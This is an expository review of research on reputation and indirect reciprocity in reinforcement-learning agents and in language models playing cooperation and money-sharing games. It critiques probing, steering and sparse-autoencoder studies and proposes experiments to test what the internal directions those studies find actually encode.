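With image scoring, Dan's refusal lowers his own score too, so even a mistaken refusal can set off a chain of others. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, theoretical studies found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when players make errors. Ohtsuki and Iwasa later identified eight rules, known as the "leading eight", that can keep it stable despite errors.

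Image scoring needs one tally per player, which the observer updates from the donor's act alone. Standing needs only one bit per player, but to update Carla's bit an observer must combine her act with Ben's standing at the time. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* calls the donor's act first-order information and the recipient's standing second-order information. An observer who missed Ben's refusal would wrongly count Carla's refusal to help him against her. A tit-for-tat player doesn't have this problem, because its single bit depends only on what the partner did to that player.

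The two rules also give selfish players different incentives. With image scoring, Carla gains a point for helping anyone and loses one for refusing anyone, so she has no selfish reason to check the recipient's score. With standing, she can refuse Ben to keep her payoff and stay in good standing, but she would lose her good standing if she refused Ana. An agent trained on its own reward therefore has a reason to track reputations among players that use standing, but little reason among players that use image scores.

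### Agents that receive reputations as labels

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave Q-learners a label for each opponent, either 0 or 1. A rule called a social norm assigned the labels. These are three of the 16 possible norms, with 1 written as "good" and 0 as "bad":

| Norm | Defects against bad | Defects against good | Cooperates with bad | Cooperates with good |
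|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | bad | bad | good | good |
| **Simple standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Stern judging** | good | bad | bad | good |

In the main experiment, ten agents played a prisoner's dilemma with random opponents, for 200 encounters per episode and 10,000 episodes. A central system assigned reputation labels using stern judging, a norm that in theory supports cooperation well. The agents still mostly learned to defect and ignore the labels. Cooperation reached only 40 per cent when the benefit was ten times the cost. When the benefit was five times the cost, agents did little better than with a norm that labelled everybody bad, although evolutionary models predict at least 70 per cent cooperation. Mutual defection is stable whatever the labels are, and the agents usually reached it before they reached cooperation.

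Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies at the five-to-one ratio. They fixed some agents to cooperate only with opponents labelled good. When these made up 20 per cent of the population, the other agents reliably learned to cooperate, mostly by the same strategy. Separately, they added a reward for how well an agent's strategy would do against itself, which raised cooperation to at most 75 per cent. Some of these agents cooperated with opponents labelled good and others with opponents labelled bad, because the labels had no built-in meaning. If such agents were neural networks, a probe could decode the label equally well from both kinds, although they respond to it in opposite ways.

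The researchers then had the agents assign the labels themselves, with a randomly chosen agent judging each encounter. Cooperation reached 80 per cent, but only when the researchers combined both remedies and held half the population fixed. About 75 per cent of the time, the agents settled on image scoring, a norm that ignores the opponent's reputation.

These agents store their strategies as tables of values, so researchers can read a strategy directly and have no hidden state to probe. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) also supplies reputations to Q-learners, but each agent sees its opponent's reputation only with a fixed probability and otherwise treats the opponent as good.

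Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, used neural networks and had recipients rate donors. They argue that standard methods struggle because an action affects an agent's reward only indirectly, through other players' ratings and later donations. Agents trained with several of these methods learned to respond the same way whatever the recipient's reputation. Their agent instead trains models of how other players donate and rate, and uses them to calculate how its actions will affect its later reward. It reached 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. When each pair could meet only once, this fell to 79 per cent, and the agent gave every donor the same rating, though its donations still depended on the recipient's reputation.

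Lin and colleagues plotted the networks' outputs for different reputations but did not examine hidden states. When other players use a standing-type rule, the agent's model of their ratings can take both the donor's act and the recipient's reputation as inputs, so a simple check would be to enter a refusal to help a bad player and see whether the model predicts a good rating.

### A contribution tally in Cleanup

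McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, built a reputation model for Cleanup, which *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* later described in more detail. At each step, every player's tally changes as follows:

new tally = 0.97 × old tally + 1 if the player cleaned, or + 0 if not.

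An act of cleaning therefore counts for about half as much after 23 steps. The tally is a fading image score, because it records how much a player cleaned but not why the player stopped. The agents receive the tallies and the picture of the game as input. They also lose about 2.7 units of reward for each unit their own tally is below the group average, and 0.18 for each unit above it.

The researchers trained 120 agents in each of two conditions and had 120 people play. In the identifiable condition, players could tell one another apart and see one another's tallies. In the anonymous condition, people saw only their own tally and the agents received tallies with heavy noise. Both people and agents cleaned and earned more in the identifiable condition, and both took turns at the river.

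The agents match human behaviour well, but this is weak evidence that they keep track of individuals. The extra reward depends on the same tallies, so the noise may have disrupted the agents' training signal as well as their information about other players. That reward also compares an agent only with the group average, which does not require knowing who cleaned. The later paper suggests a simpler explanation even for the turn-taking. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarce unless somebody else goes to clean, so an agent can learn to respond to the cleaner's departure.

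The extra reward gives agents a reason to protect their own reputations, but it doesn't encourage them to treat contributors better than free riders, which indirect reciprocity also requires.

In the identifiable condition, a probe for the tallies would only recover an input, so the anonymous condition is more promising. There, if a probe recovered a player's true tally more accurately from the hidden state than from all the noisy tallies received so far, the network would probably have added information from its observations of the river.

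### Choosing and leaving partners

Agents can also use reputations to decide whom to play with. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026), 30 agents chose partners for a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent kept a record of every other agent's last known action. When agents could learn only from their own games, exploitation became the most common outcome. When one random onlooker also recorded both players' actions in each game, over 90 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation. With 50 agents, the share fell to about 85 per cent, but adding a second onlooker brought it back above 90.

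With the onlookers' information, agents also chose a wider range of partners, averaging 4.26 different partners per episode compared with 1.5 when they relied on their own experience. Most learned tit-for-tat and applied it even when the partner's last recorded action had been against another agent, so defectors faced retaliation from agents they had never played.

When these agents watch others, ordinary program code stores each observed action in a list and feeds the list to the network that selects partners. A probe on that network would again find information the network was given as input. The list is also a crude image score that would not distinguish Carla's refusal of Ben from Ben's refusal of Ana.

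Agents that can choose their partners may have little need to know which refusals were justified, because they can avoid defectors. In the evolutionary simulations of *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, standing produced 96.2 per cent cooperation with chosen partners, and image scoring produced 96.1 per cent. With assigned partners, standing produced 84.7 per cent.

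In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed reputation. Their 20 Q-learners played 20 rounds per episode with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, either player could leave and take a random new partner it knew nothing about. Agents had one policy for the first round with a partner and a second policy for later rounds that could respond to the partner's last action.

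Most agents learned to defect in the first round and stay with their partner anyway. In later rounds they mostly cooperated or played tit-for-tat, and many left partners that defected. Mutual cooperation reached about 75 per cent. Agents that could not choose whether to stay or leave learned quickly to defect. When agents had separate policies for the first, second and later rounds, cooperation reached only about 60 per cent, because most agents now defected in the first two rounds.

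Initial defection discourages agents from repeatedly changing partners. A pair that defects once and then cooperates earns 58 points each over 20 rounds. A cheat that defects for two rounds with each partner and then leaves would earn 60 if every partner cooperated in the second round. But cooperators tend to stay together, so most players available for a new match are defectors, and a cheat that meets only defectors earns 20. The population can therefore punish cheats even though no agent knows a stranger's history. Russell and colleagues read the strategies from the agents' tables of values, which contain no record of any stranger.

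### Testing for a standing rule inside a network

No published study appears to have looked inside a learning agent for a record of a stranger's conduct that the network built itself. To test for one, a researcher could train a recurrent agent that watches other players' interactions and sometimes takes part as a donor or recipient. The agent would see who met whom and whether the donor helped, but never a score or label. Some of the other players should always refuse to help, so that justified refusals are common, and the rest should use simple standing, so that the agent has a selfish reason to track reputations. The agent should not be able to choose its partners.

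The researcher would first train a probe to tell players in good standing from those in bad standing, using games without justified refusals. In those games, every refusal is of somebody in good standing. If each player acts as donor only once, image scoring and standing agree on who is good and who is bad. The researcher would then fix the probe's weights and use it to read Carla's reputation from the agent's hidden state after each of these recordings:

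| Events the agent watches, in order | Carla's image score | Carla's standing |
|---|---|---|
| Ben refuses Ana, then Carla refuses Ben | −1 | good |
| Carla refuses Ben, then Ben refuses Ana | −1 | bad |
| Ben refuses Ana, then Carla refuses Dan | −1 | bad |
| Carla refuses Dan, then Ben refuses Ana | −1 | bad |

The top two recordings contain the same two refusals in opposite order. Ben ends in bad standing in both, so a probe that read Ben's record would give the same result for each. The bottom two test whether the probe's result depends on how recently Carla refused somebody. All four results should be the same if the probe reads an image score, but only the first should be good if it reads standing.

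The four readings could be equal even if the network tracks standing. Such a network may also store the refusals themselves, and the probe could have learned to detect those instead, since refusals and standing both predict its training labels. The researcher should therefore train a second probe on games that include justified refusals. The controls could be an untrained network, a network trained to imitate an image-scoring player, and one trained to imitate a standing player.

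The researcher could also check the agent's behaviour. If the agent uses standing, it should help Carla after the first recording and refuse her after the second. The researcher could then take the part of the hidden state that the probe reads and swap it between those two recordings, before the agent learns whom it will meet. If the agent relies on that part, its treatment of Carla should reverse, while its treatment of Ana, Ben and Dan should stay the same. The swap should not change how an image-scoring agent behaves.

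## Language models in repeated games and money-sharing tasks

Language models can play the same games if a prompt sets out the rules and lists the moves so far. A recurrent agent in Coins has to carry any record of its partner in its hidden state, but a language model has the whole history in its prompt at every move. It is therefore unsurprising if a probe finds the partner's past moves in the language model's hidden state, as it is with Harper and colleagues' players, which received running totals as input.

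The training text also includes the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and many human opinions about sharing, so a language model's variable for fairness may come entirely from human writing rather than from playing the games. The model's actions are also words, and "cooperate" has associations for it before the prompt mentions any payoffs, whereas a trained agent's actions are just numbered outputs.

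Language models respond to their partners. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered them in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models scored about as well as the best of these strategies, and when an opponent switched strategy mid-game, they adjusted within a few rounds.

### A late lean towards cooperation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds. This list is the model's hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the latest token into a score for every possible next token, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this final step to the list after an earlier layer. It gives a rough reading of the answer the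 model would produce if it stopped there. With two answers to compare, the reading is

P(Cooperate) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

where a and b are the scores of "Cooperate" and "Defect". A lead of 3 for "Cooperate" gives 0.95.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the models had to answer in one word, the three larger ones (32 to 72 billion weights) cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2 per cent of rounds. The larger models ended up defecting when they played against Llama-3-8B, so their cooperation was conditional.

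The researchers applied the lens to prompts with invented histories in which both players had always defected. In Llama-3-8B, the reading favoured defection through layer 23, rose to 0.952 for cooperation at layer 30, and ended at 0.393. They call the rise a cooperative override and say the final layer corrects it. The rise can't be a response to a cooperative partner, since the partner in these prompts had never cooperated. An earlier version of the analysis found a higher peak, near 0.99, in the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The final layer of that model did not correct the rise.

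Two of the larger models also showed a late rise. The last column of the table gives the distance from mutual defection when the models reasoned step by step before answering. On this scale, 0 means both players always defected and 2 means both always cooperated.

| Model | Highest reading for cooperation | Final reading | Distance from mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 0.952 | 0.393 | 0.04 |
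| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 0.970 | 0.589 | 0.29 |
| **Llama-3-70B** | 0.970 | 0.821 | 0.00 |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the final reading ranks the models by how cooperatively they play when they reason. To get this ranking, they describe Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation. On their own scale, 0.00 means constant defection, so the model with the most cooperative reading defected most.

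### One direction and its controls

Steering a language model means adding a direction to its hidden state while it runs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos steered Llama-3-8B with a single direction, the difference between its average hidden states for contrasting prompts. Without steering, the model's probability of defecting was 0.607. Subtracting five units of the direction at three layers raised this to 0.995. Adding fifteen units raised the probability of cooperating to 0.974, but the model's text had already deteriorated at ten units.

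They also clamped the direction, which means fixing how much of it the hidden state contains:

h′ = h + (c − h · v)v,

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the chosen amount. Setting c to 0 gives the deletion used in the removal tests described earlier. They clamped only the last token, at layer 22, and tried twenty values of c from −30 to 30. The probability of cooperation rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925, and the text stayed fluent.

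One direction therefore controls the choice, but the control experiments make it much less clear what that direction represents or whether it differs from other directions. Without clamping, the probability of cooperation is about 0.39.

| Direction clamped | Cooperation at c = −30 | Cooperation at c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| **Extracted again, sample 1** | 0.048 | 0.081 |
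| **Extracted again, sample 2** | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| **Extracted again, sample 3** | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| **Random 1** | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| **Random 2** | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| **Random 3** | 0.858 | 0.038 |

The researchers repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts. The three resulting directions were nearly identical to one another but at right angles to the original. None of them could raise the cooperation rate much above one half, though the original could.

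The random directions are a bigger problem because two of the three changed the probability of cooperation by roughly 0.7 and 0.8. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe such effects as erratic and inconsistent in sign, but a random direction has no correct sign. The third would control cooperation fairly well if it were reversed.

The original direction also has an odd effect in the Stag Hunt. In this game, two players earn 4 each by hunting a stag together. A player that hunts hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting the stag is the cooperative choice, yet adding the "cooperative" direction made the model more likely to choose hares. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that the direction does more than encode the word "Defect", but it is hard to see how an intention to cooperate could have this effect.

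### When the labels change

Replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" removed the pattern. The three larger models went from cooperating in every round to cooperating in 52, 36 and 47 per cent of rounds, while Llama-3-8B went from 2 per cent to 72. Llama-3-8B's reading also no longer showed the late rise, but peaked at layer 8 and then fell steadily to 0.150. With the original labels, the rise had persisted through the removal of the game's name and a rescaling of its payoffs.

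Llama-3-8B defected in almost every round when the prompt named the game. When the name was removed but the payoffs and labels stayed the same, it cooperated in every round if it always gave its most probable answer. The lens readings barely changed, which weakens the claim that the internal pattern they show explains the model's choice. Part of the mismatch may come from the prompts, since those for the lens left out the chat formatting used during play.

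Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Six were social dilemmas, and none of the three larger models cooperated in more than 39 per cent of rounds in any of them. They did not test steering with neutral labels, so it is unknown whether their direction affects a choice between a circle and a square.

This study's probe read the opponent's history with perfect accuracy, but it only had to distinguish constant cooperation from constant defection. A program that searched the prompt for a cooperative move by the opponent would do equally well. As the researchers acknowledge, the score shows that information about the opponent's action is present, not that the model tracks a mixed history. It also doesn't show whether the model forecasts the opponent's next move or represents the opponent's goal.

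The score also doesn't show that the model uses the record of the opponent's moves. Llama-3-8B's preferred answer was "Defect" on all 100 prompts, whatever the opponent had done. The researchers also switched off the five attention heads (parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens) that drew most on the opponent's past moves. This changed the probability of cooperation by only 0.041, compared with 0.220 when they switched off every head in one layer.

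A harder test would use pairs of mixed histories in which both players cooperate equally often and only the order of moves differs. The opponent would copy the model's last move in one history and ignore it in the other, so counting words in the prompt would not distinguish the two.

### Identifying the opponent in writing

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and may name the opponent's strategy as they do. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, over 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five fixed opponents. The prompt gave the model the last ten rounds and the chance of another round (70 per cent), but not the name of the game or of the opponent's strategy.

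The researchers cut the text off after every sentence of reasoning and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's strategy and one about its own next move. They treated the probabilities of the answers as the model's belief and its intended action. This is a less demanding test than probing the hidden state, because the question itself lists the five strategies.

| Opponent | Best reply | Identified correctly, before → after reasoning | Probability of best action, before → after |
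|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | defect | 0.02 → 0.88 | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| **Always defects** | defect | 0.91 → 0.96 | 0.34 → 0.94 |
| **Random** | defect | 0.00 → 0.26 | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| **Grim trigger** | cooperate until the first defection, then defect | 0.10 → 0.21 | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | cooperate | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.71 → 0.35 |

Against the random player, the model chose well but identified its opponent only slightly more often than chance (one in five). Defection is the best reply to a random player, and the model also tends to defect when it is unsure, so its good play is not evidence that it had identified its opponent.

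Tit-for-tat is the one opponent against which lasting cooperation earns the most even after a defection, and reasoning made the model's choices against it worse. With a 70 per cent chance of continuing after each round, steady cooperation earns an expected 10 points, only slightly more than the 9.8 from alternating between defection and cooperation, while constant defection earns 7.3. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, the correct identification had appeared earlier in its reasoning. In one such round, the model identified its opponent as tit-for-tat, then came across one of its own old defections in the history and abandoned the idea within a few sentences.

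That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test is easy to pass. The model's answers changed sharply from sentence to sentence, and tit-for-tat was probably its default guess for any partner that sometimes cooperated, so it was likely to come up at some point. A fair comparison would count how often "tit-for-tat" came up briefly against the other opponents. The wrong answer is also sometimes reasonable. After ten rounds of mutual defection, nothing in the prompt distinguishes a tit-for-tat player from one that always defects.

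Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube also found that belief tended to come before action. For every opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than the reverse. The belief settled 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning against constant defectors and 88 per cent through against tit-for-tat, while the action usually settled only at the very end. However, they prompted the model to think first about what its opponent was likely to do and then about which action would serve it best. A model that followed this instruction would produce the same sequence even if its belief about the opponent did not affect its choice.

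The researchers also read the model's hidden states, using a relative of the logit lens that accounts for how later layers, on average, transform a hidden state. In one round against tit-for-tat, the word "exploit" appeared in these readings 605 tokens before the model wrote it. Related words were most common against the random player and the constant cooperator, and least common against the constant defector. The researchers interpret the early reading as fear of exploitation by the opponent. But the constant cooperator never exploits anybody, and in those games the model did the exploiting. A variable about a partner has to specify who is exploiting whom, which can't be determined from a list of words.

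The study did not edit the model's hidden states. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited those of gpt-oss-20b in a grid world with a key, a locked door and no other player. Before the model began reasoning, probes could read from it with perfect accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The model still chose badly at times. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall.

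Adding a direction associated with a chosen action to the model's hidden state produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing the whole hidden state for the last twelve tokens of reasoning with one from another decision produced the intended action in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. When the researchers appended a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched in every case where its probability for its eventual action was below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

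A model's written reasoning serves as memory outside the network, and a researcher can edit it directly. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence that named an action, so their result shows that the model follows its own text, but not that its beliefs about the world guide its choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, a better test would be to insert "the opponent copies my last move", without saying what to do. If the model then cooperates more, but doesn't after a sentence of equal length about an opponent that plays at random, its written view of the partner affects its play.

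### Features for giving

Economists measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a stranger who has no say. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for what controls giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary:

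h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Nearly all the f values are zero at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, which they infer from the text that activates it or the tokens it makes more probable.

Zhang and colleagues gave the model two prompts that were identical except that one described the decision maker as "generous" and the other as "selfish". They subtracted one prompt's hidden state from the other's and scored each feature by how far it pointed along the difference. They kept features that had strong scores of the same sign in this pair and in eight variants with other sums of money or other adjectives. They took the top 2,048 from more than eight million features.

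Describing the model as selfish changed how much it gave far more than describing it as generous. It gave away 46.4 per cent of the money with no description, 49.1 per cent when described as a generous decision maker, and 22.1 per cent when described as a selfish one. The contrast that defines these "altruism" features is therefore mostly between selfishness and the model's ordinary behaviour.

To test whether the features affect giving, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with its value under the selfish prompt. The features that affected giving were those more active on multi-step reasoning problems than on tasks such as judging the mood of a sentence. Replacing them cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, a little over a third of the gap between the prompts. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen features from outside the two main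 groups cut it by 0.6 points.

They then combined 655 features into one steering vector and applied it under the neutral prompt. Adding the vector moved gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The vector also worked in games they had not used to derive it. In the trust game, the model sends part of its money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner may return some. The model sent 16.4 per cent without steering, 43.2 per cent with the vector added and 2.8 per cent with it subtracted. Contributions to a public fund shifted in the same way.

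Another transfer result counts against interpreting the vector as concern for the partner. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. When the model was the responder, adding the vector raised the smallest offer it would accept. A responder that cared more about the proposer's earnings should accept smaller offers. The increase is consistent with a norm of equal division, or simply with a tendency to answer with numbers nearer 50.

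The second possibility is plausible because the researchers labelled features by the tokens they promote. They counted a feature that promotes "0" or "zero" as self-interest and one that promotes "50" or "split" as fairness. These features had a large effect on giving, while features associated with words like "sad" or "happy" had little. In every version of the dictator prompt, a larger number from the model meant more money for the other player.

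As a placebo test, Zhang and colleagues steered the model on three numerical puzzles, such as finding the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $12 and the bat costs $10 more. The answers hardly changed, which suggests that the vector does not alter numerical answers in general. This evidence is limited because each puzzle, unlike a decision about dividing money, has one right answer, and the model may give that answer too high a probability for modest steering to change it. A closer placebo is a task they included for another reason, in which the model splits $100 between a safe and a risky asset. The task has the same format as the dictator game but no recipient, so any effect of steering there cannot depend on another player's welfare.

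### Generous and agreeable personas

Other researchers extract a direction for a whole character trait without using a dictionary. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) instructed Qwen 2.5-7B to be altruistic or self-interested when responding to 50 moral dilemmas. Their persona vector for altruism is the average difference between the model's hidden states under the two instructions. Adding three times this vector raised giving in the dictator game from $15 to $55.

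Subtracting it did not reliably make the model selfish, and strong subtraction even increased giving, so altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. This is hard to reconcile with a single variable that sets how much the model weighs a partner's reward.

Sun and Zhang also found that what a model says can differ from how it plays. They built a vector for forgiveness and tested it in a trust game with a partner that had previously kept everything. As they added more of the vector, a second language model rated the player's explanations as more forgiving, so the vector would have seemed to work if they had scored only the explanations. But the player also sent less money. At high strength, it wrote about carefully rebuilding trust and sent around $30.

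They also derived a separate pair of vectors for expecting other people to be altruistic or forgiving, which are the most relevant to partner modelling. These changed the model's predictions of what another player would do more than the vectors for its own altruism and forgiveness did. The model thus seems to represent its own generosity and other people's at least partly separately. But the vectors came from instructions to be optimistic or pessimistic about people in general, so they may not encode anything about a particular partner.

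In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model towards agreeableness in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Against partners that moved at random, the model's median rate of defecting in reply to a defection fell from 1.00 to 0.25. Its median rate of cooperating once the partner returned to cooperation rose from 0 to 0.75.

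By these medians, the steered model cooperated about three-quarters of the time whichever move the partner had just made. Steering therefore increased cooperation without producing reciprocity. The agreeable model also cooperated in 44 per cent of rounds with a partner that always defected, whereas the unsteered model never did.

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) used sparse autoencoder features and neutral labels, with project "green" standing for cooperation and project "blue" for defection. The model chose its fourth move after each of the 64 possible three-round histories. In Gemma-2B, adding or subtracting a feature for "sacrifice" changed the average probability of defection from 22 to 69 per cent. Doing the same with a feature for the word "green" changed it from 23 to 95 per cent, and with one for "blue" from 80 to 4 per cent.

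Chojnacki treats the colour features as a check that the method works, which they are. They also show that neutral labels don't stop wording from affecting play, since a feature that promotes an action's name changes play at least as much as one with a moral name.

The features' moral names are poor guides to their effects. A "trust" feature, which one might expect to matter most, changed defection by 3 points. A "good faith" feature in Llama-3-8B changed it by 28, but adding the feature lowers defection according to the main text and raises it according to the appendix. The features with large effects were the most extreme of thousands tested, so some of them would probably look meaningful by chance.

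### Welfare, persona or words

Except for the studies of expectations and written beliefs, all these studies obtained their directions by changing the description of the model, contrasting prompts about its own play, or looking up features with suggestive names. None varied how well the partner was doing while holding everything else fixed. A direction found by contrasting "generous" with "selfish" can capture a persona, a norm of equal shares or a preference for certain numbers. There is no particular reason to expect it to capture the recipient's welfare, because the recipient is the same anonymous stranger in both prompts.

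The evidence that wording drives behaviour is strongest in the prisoner's dilemma, where changing two labels removed the late rise. A persona better explains the results on agreeableness and altruism, where steering changed behaviour across many situations and also changed the accompanying explanations. Neither sensitivity to wording nor a persona amounts to cooperative intent in a demanding sense. An agent with that intent should choose an action for its effect on the partner, whatever the action is called.

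To look for a welfare variable, a researcher could start with pairs of prompts that differ only in the partner's circumstances, such as whether the partner has already received $5 or $500. The researcher would take the average difference in hidden states as the direction for "the partner is badly off", then add it to the model's hidden states in new tasks. The table gives the expected results if adding this direction affects giving.

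| Task | If the direction encodes the partner's welfare | If it encodes a generous persona | If it promotes certain numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two recipients, with the edit applied to one** | gives more to that one | gives more to both | states similar numbers for both |
| **Model states how much it will keep** | keeps less | keeps less | states the same number as when giving |
| **Money is worthless to the recipient** | no change | probably gives more anyway | states the same number |

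The first task would need a separate hidden state for each recipient. A language model provides this because each name has its own position in the prompt, so the researcher could edit the state at one name without editing the other.

Repeated games allow a similar check for whether a model keeps a record of its partner's conduct. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the actions "blue" and "yellow", and compares games against the same opponent with games in which the opponent changes each round. An edit meaning "this opponent has defected" should lower cooperation in the next round if the opponent stays, but should have little effect if a stranger replaces it, unless the edit has made the model warier of everyone.
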